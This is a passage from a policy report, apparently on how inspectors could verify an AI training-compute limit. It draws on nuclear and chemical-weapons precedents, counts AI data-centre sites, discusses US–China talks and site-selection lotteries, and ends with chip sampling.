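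| Training limit | Time to reach it with 10,000 chips | Time to reach it with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 289 days |

With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the smaller site would need a check about every nine months and the larger one about every month. A reliable log would allow longer intervals only if inspectors accepted discovering a run after it had finished. The inspectorate would also have to calculate how long any group of sites that could pool their chips would take to reach the limit.

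Nuclear inspectors can measure material long after someone has produced it, an advantage that this calculation cannot reproduce. They add a plant's receipts to its opening stock, subtract its shipments, and compare the result with the material on site. If inspectors regain access to Iran's uranium, they can still weigh it and look for a shortfall. An AI inspectorate that missed a month could still count the chips, but without trustworthy records it could not measure the computing they did that month.

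Someone can also copy a finished AI model without changing the original, whereas removing 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves 8 kg less behind. Inspectors could therefore find every declared chip and model in place and still have no evidence about copies elsewhere.

The threshold would also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The amount of plutonium physically required for a bomb does not fall each year, though some physicists argue that a skilled designer could use much less than 8 kg. If the computation required to train a model halved every year, a model that needed 8 × 10^25 FLOP when the agreement began would need only 10^25 three years later. A site with 10,000 chips could then train it in 29 days instead of 231 with the same hardware.

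To give inspectors the same chance of stopping such a run, the agreement would have to lower the training limit and shorten the interval between checks. The IAEA did not renegotiate its agreements with states when it revised its estimates of how long each route to a weapon would take. An AI inspectorate would need similar authority to change its timetable, and would probably have to use that authority far more often.

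## How many AI sites there are, and the share in the United States and China

An inspectorate needs to know how many sites it must cover to turn a timetable into a yearly number of visits. Nobody has a complete list of AI sites, but public counts suggest about 100 very large ones and a few hundred to a few thousand smaller ones, depending on the minimum size counted. Most of the computing power that outsiders can locate is in the United States, and China is a distant second. The OPCW wrote its rules for an industry with plants in 79 states, so they may be a poor fit for an AI agreement.

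### Counting developers and sites

Developers are easier to count than sites. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI train models at or near the frontier in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are among the leaders in China. The worldwide total is plausibly 10 to 20 developers, depending on how far behind the best models a developer can be and still count. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* attributes nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models to the United States and China.

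Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, so an inspectorate that visited only these developers' chips would miss most of the world's supply. Inspecting the wider supply would still involve few owners. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

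The best public source on sites is Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres, which listed 99 in late November 2026. Their combined IT power, meaning the electricity capacity for the computers alone, was 15.7 gigawatts. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.246 gigawatts. Epoch usually counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. A treaty would need its own definition, because an operator could otherwise split or merge its sites on paper to change how many visits it receives.

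The table shows how much of the listed power the largest sites hold. The figures for 10 and 30 sites are estimates that assume sizes fall smoothly with rank. The last column assumes a site's share of power matches its share of computing.

| Largest listed sites | Share of listed power | Approximate share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (each over 1,000 MW) | 15% | 7% |
| 5 (each over 600 MW) | 28% | 13% |
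| 10 | about 40% | 18% |
| 30 | 65–75% | 29–34% |
| 99 | 100% | 45% |

The 45% comes from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which compares the listed sites with estimated chip sales. The estimate has a wide 90% confidence interval, from 30% to 78%. Coverage has also become harder to increase. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for 86 sites in September, and the 13 sites added since then raised the share by only one percentage point, partly because the world total also grew.

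The chips missing from Epoch's list are probably in many smaller sites. Epoch generally includes a site if it will reach roughly 100 megawatts when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. If the 99 listed sites hold 45% of world compute, and the rest delivers as much compute per watt, the list omits about 19 gigawatts. The number of missing sites depends on their average size.

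| Average size of an unlisted site | Unlisted sites | Total with the 99 | Range of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 190 | 290 | 140–470 |
| 50 MW | 380 | 480 | 190–830 |
| 10 MW | 1,900 | 2,000 | 540–3,800 |

The range reflects only Epoch's uncertainty about its coverage. Many small sites probably use older chips that need more power for the same computing, which would raise the totals.

An agreement's training limit largely determines which of these groups of sites matters. With recent chips, a site of about 100 megawatts can match the computing speed of 100,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A 10-megawatt site with the same chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in the same time. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP could start with a list much like Epoch's, although they would still have to watch for smaller sites pooling their chips. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, they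 would have perhaps 2,000 sites to cover.

Any list would also go out of date quickly. Epoch's figure for Colossus 2 was 946 megawatts at the start of November and rose by 300 megawatts by the end of the month. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's data, shows the combined computing capacity of the listed sites growing from 4.6 million to 13.9 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip) in the year to September 2026. Owners' plans would bring that total to about 43 million by September 2027.

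The largest sites will probably remain American for some time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the planned capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 2,263 megawatts in 2028, almost twice that of today's largest site. According to the same page, about one power estimate in five is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. A site listed at 100 megawatts could easily be 75 or 135, so an inspectorate that relied on outside estimates would often put sites on the wrong side of a threshold. It could find out which side a site is on by reading the electricity meters on a first visit.

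### How much is in China, and how much elsewhere

Most estimates of national shares come from an older Epoch database of GPU clusters. In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues used it to find that the United States had about 75% of the computing power they could identify and China had 15%. Their data covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world total and is now out of date because of later construction. *Compute Power by Geography*, an unofficial calculation by Visuals for Humans using later data, gives 77.6% for the United States and 10.8% for China, but only 482 of the 786 clusters had both a confirmed location and performance data.

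Both estimates could be far too low for China. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, along with 14 national supercomputing centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres. Many of the 633 probably hold no AI chips, but an analyst would still have to rule those out. If a quarter of the compute missing from Epoch's current list were in China, that quarter alone would be 14% of the world total.

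The known Chinese sites are much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch puts Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 169 megawatts but only about 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it believes the site uses the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment at both sites, but the two-and-a-half-fold difference in computing power depends on which chips are inside, which an inspector could check in an afternoon.

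American sales records will reveal less about Chinese capacity as China makes more of its own chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy under licence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to learn how China uses its computing power, Washington needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which sellers and cloud companies identify their buyers.

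The rest of the world probably has 10% to 15% of the total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives Europe about 5%. The largest site outside the United States and China in Epoch AI's summaries is DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, listed at 473 megawatts, fifth in the world at the time. Figures for the Gulf are mostly for planned capacity. In 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with an eventual capacity of 5 gigawatts, about a quarter of the total facility power of the 99 sites on Epoch's list. If the partners finish it, the Gulf could have a larger share of compute than Europe has today.

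### Why the OPCW's ceiling would fail

Under the OPCW's ceiling for OCPFs and Schedule 3 plants, a state with 200 declared AI sites would receive at most 13 inspections a year, or one per site about every 15 years. Inspecting every site monthly, as the IAEA's goal requires for plutonium, would take 2,400 inspections a year.

Under the ceiling, inspectors would also visit the wrong places. The table shows this for a hypothetical agreement with 300 sites, most of them in two states.

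| | Declared sites | Maximum visits a year | Visits per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 200 | 13 | 0.07 |
| China | 60 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 20 other states with two sites each | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |

The United States and China have 87% of the sites but could receive only 24% of the visits. A data centre in one of the small states could receive more than 20 times as many visits as an American one. This is because every state receives an allowance of three visits before the 5% is added. The allowance helps to spread inspections in an industry with hundreds of plants in several countries and dozens in many others, but it makes up most of the quota when most states have one or two sites.

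A ceiling of 50% of each state's sites, without the allowance, would correct the distribution, because the United States and China could then receive 130 of 150 visits. But most members would vote every year on a budget for inspecting two other countries, either of which could weaken the inspectorate by withholding money or access. The two countries might reasonably ask why they should not inspect each other directly.

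### New START's equal quotas

Under New START, the last treaty to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory from 2011. Ten were for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, where inspectors could, for example, choose a missile and count its warheads. The other eight were for places that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair sites, or places where a party had converted or destroyed weapons. Russia had about 35 facilities open to inspection when the treaty began, so American inspectors could visit each one about every two years.

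Under the same quota, inspecting 200 American data centres once each would take 11 years. The quota would be more useful if Chinese inspectors could choose which sites to visit, since the 18 largest on Epoch's list probably hold more than half of the listed power. But they could not visit all 18 every month, and an operator who knew that inspectors always went to the largest sites could use a smaller one.

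The United States and Russia did not inspect each other for almost the last six of New START's 15 years. Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. A bilateral agreement has no secretariat to keep working when relations collapse, although an international body can also lose access, as the IAEA has at Iran's damaged sites.

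In two-party arms control agreements, states have nearly always inspected each other. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) analysed 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. In 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%), the parties used their own inspectors. In agreements among several states, the share was 53%, and the rest relied on a body the treaty created or on an existing organisation.

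Two teams working with this database reached different conclusions about how to inspect AI. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight, in which governments inspect AI developers, while states prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, expect that bilateral exchanges would not be enough and propose a new organisation modelled partly on the OPCW. They argue that governments would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political, and that hundreds of separate mutual inspections would be difficult to coordinate.

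The 95% figure reflects the choices of governments, mostly two nuclear superpowers that already had large intelligence services. It does not show that their own inspectors caught more violations. The 61 cases are also not 61 independent decisions, because a single treaty can contribute several mechanisms. With only two main parties, the coordination problem would be small at first, but it would grow if AI sites spread to many more countries.

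The data support an international body most strongly for investigating suspected violations. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional inspectors handled nine of 13 challenge verifications, although they ran only 21% of all mechanisms. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when a violator had a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. In a dispute between the United States and China, the trigger would help only if both had accepted it in advance and still let the inspectors in.

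### Equal quotas, quotas by compute and host states

New START gave both sides the same number of visits because it set the same limits for both, including 1,550 deployed warheads each. AI computing is divided much less equally between the United States and China. The table divides 100 visits a year between the 200 American and 60 Chinese sites in the earlier example. Its last row uses the national shares from Visuals for Humans.

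| Rule | Visits in the US | Visits in China | Per US site | Per Chinese site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | 50 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| By number of sites | 77 | 23 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| By computing power | 88 | 12 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Equal quotas are the easiest to defend at home, since each government can say it gave up no more than it received. They also don't require the two sides to agree on how much computing each has. China could object that each of its sites would receive more than three times as many visits as a US site, although its sites hold far less computing power.

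If inspections were allocated by computing power, most would go to sites where the largest training runs are possible. The United States would then have to accept seven times as many inspections as China, including at sites that serve its military or hold the leading developers' secrets. This rule would also reward concealment, because a state that left a tenth of its chips off its declaration would both hide those chips and receive fewer inspections. American negotiators would probably stress this problem, since outsiders have a poor idea of China's total.

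A fairer rule would give sites of the same size the same chance of a visit in either country, with a minimum number of visits to each country. The minimum would stop a country from escaping inspection by declaring very little. The United States would still receive more visits, but only because it has more large sites, and its share of visits would fall if China built more.

Either rule still has to deal with third states. Inspectors under a treaty between Washington and Beijing would have no right to enter a data centre in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi, and a company could move a training run there. The 1987 ban on American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for extending inspections to host countries, because the European states that hosted the missiles agreed separately to admit the other side's inspectors. But those states were allies of the superpowers that owned the missiles,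 whereas a data centre may belong to a local company with customers from several countries.

Host states could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a say in the inspection rules or secure access to chips. They also have ties to both the United States and China. VOA (2026) reports that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed a US-led declaration on AI supply chains in November. Malaysia has joined a Chinese-led AI organisation, while Kazakhstan belongs to both the American and Chinese groups, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. A host that trusts neither power's inspectors might prefer an international team.

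American policy could reduce the number of foreign sites that need inspecting. In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. President Trump said he would go further and forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers. A ban would make inspectors' work simpler and put even more of the world's computing in the United States.

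### Whether anyone could verify China's compliance

David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, rejects the idea of an agreement enforced by inspections. In September 2026 he said that China had already refused to slow its development of advanced AI, and that nobody could check its promises as the United States had once checked the Soviet Union's: "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

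He makes a good case about hidden sites and about how operators use their chips, since inspectors learn little about either by visiting declared sites. A country with hundreds of large data centres also has many places to hide a cluster.

The claim is too broad for large, declared sites. Epoch's analysts have estimated the capacity of Horinger and Zhangbei without Chinese permission. According to data that Globaia republishes, they inferred which cooling units at Zhangbei were idle in December 2025 from the snow in their fans. Chip counts would be much more reliable if inspectors could go inside, and an agreement would exist partly to give them that access. The United States' inability to verify Chinese compliance without inspections is a reason to ask for them.

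It is also uncertain whether China has refused. In September its Foreign Ministry criticised "fearmongering" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, reads this as an objection to Amodei's framing, not a position on any particular limit. Chinese regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, but letting Americans do so would be a very different step.

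Others argue that cooperation can begin before verification is possible. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the two presidents needed only to acknowledge shared risks, since a formal agreement might be close to impossible. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Incident warnings and shared test methods need little inspection because both sides gain from using them honestly. The same is not true of a limit on training, so these arguments support the talks but do not answer David Sacks's point about verification.

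China also distrusts the United States. Before the September summit, an account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could start only after the United States showed that safety rules bound its own companies. Reciprocal inspections could help with that demand too, since Chinese inspectors would visit sites in the United States, which has most of the world's largest.

### US–China talks up to December 2026

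The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. Trump and Xi decided in Beijing in May 2026 to open an official dialogue, two years after the previous one under President Biden. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they established it and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments' statements described an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due by the end of November. In mid-November the incident channel was still not working.

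Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors at a data centre could do little to check it, because the agreement concerns how armed forces make decisions.

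In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. None of the announced commitments limits training or chips, or gives either side a right to inspect. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out an international inspectorate more firmly than reciprocal visits between the two countries.

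His ability to deliver even a bilateral treaty is doubtful. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of the agenda.

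## Choosing AI sites by declared data and outside evidence

Inspectors, whether from an international body or the two main powers, will have to choose among hundreds of AI sites. They can base the choice on what states declare, what outsiders can observe, or a comparison of the two. Epoch AI's database of large data centres shows how much analysts can learn about a site without going inside, and how large their errors can be.

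### From cooling equipment to a number of chips

Epoch's analysts find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. An AI data centre usually has a combination of features that a warehouse or factory lacks: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many chips can run. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculates

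IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. A second formula converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the network equipment.

For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, Epoch's six sources put each building's total power at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. Dividing by 1.4, Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and other losses at such sites, leaves 105 megawatts for computing. Nvidia B200 chips use up to 1.2 kilowatts each, but a building full of them needs about 2.1 kilowatts of this computing power per chip, so it can hold about 50,000. The highest of the six power figures would give 65,000.

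Estimates that rely on cooling alone can be much worse. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or twice what Epoch's model predicts, although the estimates Epoch could check against other evidence fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

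Even an accurate estimate of cooling capacity is safer as an upper limit on a building's computing than as a measure of it. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's model estimated the capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts each building's IT power at only 79 megawatts. Spare towers for hot days and breakdowns may explain part of the difference.

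Images also give some evidence of whether a site is running. At Huawei's Horinger site in China, Epoch AI treated coloured streaks on the fans as a sign that they were spinning, and water vapour above the towers as a sign that a building was still operating. Neither sign shows how many racks are full, so Epoch reduced its estimates for the site to about 76% of capacity, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding area.

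### What each indicator can reveal

An inspectorate would also have the state's own declarations. The first table lists declared data that could help it choose sites. Any of these data can look suspicious for an innocent reason.

| Declared indicator | What it reveals | Innocent cause of a suspicious reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Maximum computing speed | Chips in transit, in storage or away for repair |
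| Power contracts | How far the site could grow | Capacity reserved for a later expansion |
| Network layout | How many chips could work on one training run | Fast links that serve large models to users |
| Workload reports | Who used the chips, for what and for how long | Crashed jobs, maintenance or faulty logging |

The outside indicators come mainly from the methods that Wasil and colleagues describe.

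| Outside indicator | What it reveals | Innocent cause of the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling and construction | An ordinary cloud data centre, or a building still waiting for chips |
| Heat | Whether a building is in use | A factory or cryptocurrency mine |
| Grid load | Electricity used and changes over time | Other heavy industry on the same line |
| Customs and sales records | Chips entering a country or reaching a buyer | A distributor's stock, or replacements for old chips |
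| Financial records | Large purchases and hidden owners | Ordinary expansion through a subsidiary |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, false logs and the purpose of a job | A misunderstanding or a personal grievance |

A building could realistically be finished before there are enough chips to fill it. Tom's Hardware reports that China can put up a one-gigawatt building much faster than its industry can make the chips for it.

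Violators can also suppress most of the outside signals. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could put a data centre underground, release its heat into a large body of water, or place it inside a power plant to mask its electricity use. It could buy through shell companies, or avoid customs records by making its own chips. Leaks from insiders are harder to prevent, but a state can keep the project small and stop employees from contacting inspectors. As a partial answer, Wasil and colleagues propose interviewing staff regularly. If inspectors interview many employees on every visit, a whistleblower does not stand out by talking to them.

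A mismatch between declared data and outside evidence is often the most useful signal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives two examples. In April 2025 a company building a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The same month, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had permits for 15. xAI later removed the excess turbines.

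Chips are harder to count from outside than turbines. One in five of Epoch's power estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4, so about 40 of 200 honest sites would appear to differ from their declarations by more than that. If errors are equally common in both directions, about 20 of those sites would appear to have more power than they declared. A building with 50,000 declared chips could also hold another 20,000 without exceeding the same margin.

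A second indicator would remove many of the false alarms. If sales records wrongly flagged one honest site in ten, only about two of the 20 would remain under suspicion. This works only if the two indicators' errors have different causes. A company that was late in declaring a new building would set off both, because it would have installed cooling and bought chips that were missing from its declaration. The inspectorate should therefore use such evidence to make a visit more likely, and leave the inspectors who go there to decide guilt.

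### Three ways to share out 40 visits

Suppose an inspectorate can make 40 visits a year to 200 declared sites and has given each site a score. Forty sites score 50, sixty score 15 and a hundred score 1. An equal lottery would give every site a 20% chance of a visit each year. The inspectorate could instead visit the 40 highest-scoring sites every year.

A weighted lottery combines the two. It gives every site the same minimum chance and divides the remaining visits in proportion to the scores:

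chance of a visit = m + (V − N × m) × s ÷ S

Here m is the minimum chance of a visit, V the number of visits, N the number of sites, s the site's score and S the sum of all the scores. With a 5% minimum, ten of the 40 visits are needed to give every site that minimum, and the other 30 are allocated in proportion to the scores, which add up to 3,000. A site that scores 50 has a chance of 5% + 30 × 50 ÷ 3,000, or 55%.

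| Sites | Equal lottery | Highest scores only | Weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 sites scoring 50 | 20% | 100% | 55% |
| 60 sites scoring 15 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 100 sites scoring 1 | 20% | 0% | 6% |

If inspectors visit only the highest-scoring sites, the other 160 face no risk from routine inspection. More thorough checks at the visited sites would not change this, nor would repeating the process next year unless the ranking changes. Even if the scores were secret, an operator could guess after a few years without a visit that its site was not on the list. It could also stay off the list by declaring fewer chips than it had, and no routine visit would test that declaration.

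Under the weighted lottery, one of the lowest-scoring sites still has a 54% chance of going ten years without a visit. But if a violator pooled the chips of ten such sites, inspectors would have about a 46% chance of visiting at least one of them within a year.

The weighted lottery makes sense when a violation is worth much less at a low-scoring site than at a high-scoring one. If all 200 sites were equally useful to a violator, it would pick one with a 6% chance of a visit, and the equal lottery's 20% chance would deter it better. If every visit to a violating site finds the violation, then by the deterrence condition given earlier, a 20% chance of a visit deters violations with gains of up to a quarter of the loss from being caught. A 55% chance deters violations with gains of up to 1.2 times that loss, and a 6% chance deters those with gains of up to about 6% of it. Ideally, the inspectorate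 would set the chances so that cheating was equally unattractive at every site.

The inspectorate could draw the sites by placing them in random order along a line, giving each a length equal to its chance of a visit. The line would be 40 units long. Inspectors would pick a random point in the first unit, then visit the site at that point and at each one-unit step after it. This produces exactly 40 visits and gives every site its intended chance.

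With one draw a year, a site that had been inspected would face no more inspections until the next year. Drawing ten visits each quarter would remove this safe period, but some sites would be visited more than once, so the chance that a top-scoring site receives at least one visit in the year would fall from 55% to about 45%.

### Who writes the score, and who sees it

The OPCW's Secretariat devised the A15 score itself, so governments can object that they never approved its weights. An AI treaty could avoid part of this problem by defining what its score measures. The time a site would need to exceed the training limit is a good candidate, because it can be calculated from the number and speed of the chips. The inspectorate's technical staff could then write the formula, and a panel with experts from all the main host states could review it.

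Publishing the formula would let each government check that the inspectorate treats its sites like everyone else's. It would also show a violator which sites receive the fewest visits and how to lower a site's score. Publication does the least harm if sites are chosen by a lottery in which every site keeps some minimum chance of inspection, whatever its score. If the score rises smoothly with computing power, operators have less reason to declare an amount just under a threshold.

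The inspectorate could publish the part of the formula that uses declared data and keep the outside evidence confidential. To prevent abuse, the treaty could let confidential evidence raise a site's chance of inspection to at most double its published level, and never lower it. At the end of each year, auditors could compare the confidential scores with the inspections carried out.

Any score would need frequent updates as chips improve. According to Epoch AI, the first Google building in Omaha began operating in 2024 with 79 megawatts and the computing power of about 40,000 H100s. The third, in 2026, added the equivalent of 111,000 H100s with the same power. Epoch expects a fifth building in 2028 to add about 400,000, also with 79 megawatts. A score based on megawatts would be the same for the first and fifth buildings, although the fifth could finish the same training run in a tenth of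 the time.

Counting chips has the same weakness if the inspectorate ignores their speed. The inspectorate would have to recalculate computing speed before every draw, and operators would have to report large deliveries promptly. Satellite images might not show an upgrade if new chips went into an existing building with enough power and cooling.

### Using one government's intelligence

American and Chinese intelligence agencies will probably know things about each other's sites that an inspectorate does not. If a tip alone could trigger a visit, either government could send inspectors to a rival's most sensitive laboratories, or waste their time at harmless sites to protect an ally. But an inspectorate that refused all tips would lose some of the best evidence.

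The IAEA uses intelligence to decide where to look but has insisted on testing it before reporting a violation. An AI inspectorate could also limit how many visits are based on tips. If it reserved four of the 40 visits for tips, with no more than two a year based on information from the same government, the lottery would keep 36. A top-scoring site's chance of being drawn would fall only from 55% to 49.5%, and a low-scoring site's from 6% to 5.4%, so even a government that lied in every tip could not greatly distort the rest of the programme.

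The inspectorate's own analysts would first look for evidence supporting a tip in images, sales records or declarations. They could also record how often each government's tips proved useful. Mixing visits prompted by tips with the lottery visits would help protect sources, because the host would not know which were which. But the host might still guess if inspectors went straight to one locked room.

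### Finding sites that nobody declared

The lottery covers only declared sites, so the search for others needs separate staff and a right to enter unlisted places. If the agreement requires states to declare all large sites, inspectors can prove a violation by finding tens of thousands of chips at an undeclared one, without establishing what the chips were doing.

Finding such a site is the difficult part. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images work well for following construction at known sites but poorly for finding unknown data centres. It puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, one set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million, more than the OPCW's annual budget. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and large buildings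 but are too coarse to show cooling fans. Google Earth has free images sharp enough to show the fans on some cooling towers, but free images that sharp are often out of date.

Analysts usually need a clue before they can find a data centre. Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that the company had data centres there. Its staff searched the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. A government hiding a site would try to prevent any report of its location. Some data centres also lack the usual visible signs, such as Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious outside cooling fans even though one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

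### Why no state has used the OPCW's challenge inspection

Once a site's location is known, inspectors can get inside through a challenge inspection. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that such an inspection can last up to 84 hours and that the OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it. This requires a three-quarters majority, or 31 of the Council's 41 members, so a suspected state would find it hard to block a request.

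Yet no member requested a challenge inspection between the treaty's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). There were no requests even though, by 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty and Cuba had accused the United States of breaking it at Guantanamo Bay.

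According to Tucker, a government deciding whether to request an inspection weighs the politics of the accusation, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear that the other side will retaliate with its own request. If the first inspection found nothing, it could also damage the treaty's credibility, and the accuser would look dishonest or badly informed even if the host had moved the evidence.

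According to the OPCW, states have also asked for special missions suited to particular cases instead of using the challenge procedure, which dates from a different security and political environment. The OPCW has carried out such missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Many of these cases concerned the use or threatened use of chemicals, where a state wanted help investigating an attack and did not need to force an inspection of a rival's factory.

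Syria is the hardest case for the view that the mere existence of a challenge inspection procedure deters violations. The country had declared only 26 sites, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, far fewer than the number of undeclared locations now under suspicion. The United States responded to the April 2018 chemical attack on Douma with air strikes and did not request a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examines that choice. OPCW teams visited eight undeclared Syrian locations in November 2025 and January 2026 with the cooperation of a new government.

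The OPCW could not have filled the gap by itself. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the Director-General told members that the Secretariat cannot start an investigation without them. It might also struggle to respond quickly to a request, because as of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use.

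Fear of retaliation would be strong in an AI agreement dominated by the United States and China, since each could retaliate against a challenge immediately. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an automatic trigger for unusual computing activity. It would help mainly at sites inspectors already know about, because undeclared sites send the inspectorate no activity data.

For hidden sites, the treaty could instead let each side make a few short-notice visits a year, say three, to any place it chose, without giving a reason. The visits would become routine, and a government would not have to reveal the intelligence behind its choice. The host would worry about spying, especially at military sites, but British officials concluded from trial inspections that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. Inspectors looking for a data centre might need to see only the power supply,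 the cooling equipment and a few rooms.

Challenge inspections would also need their own budget. Tucker's workshop discussed a hypothetical case in which the OPCW sent 30 inspectors to a large chemical complex and had to cut routine industry visits to pay for the inspection. If an AI inspectorate had the same problem, a state could reduce routine visits to its declared sites by provoking suspicion about an empty building.

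## Sampling chips and racks inside one data centre

Ten inspectors who each examine 1,000 chips a year would need a decade to examine every chip at a site with 100,000 AI chips. They can examine a random sample instead, and the sample can be small if a violation would involve a large share of the site's chips. A sample of 14 is enough to catch a training run that uses a fifth of the site's chips, but finding false entries that affect 1% of the chips takes a sample of about 300. Both figures assume that inspectors recognise a violation when they examine a chip involved in one, which can be harder than choosing the sample.

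### Shavit's plan for catching a training run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed using such samples to enforce limits on training. (Chinchilla was a 2022 language model from the AI company DeepMind.) The plan would let inspectors find out what a chip did before the inspection.

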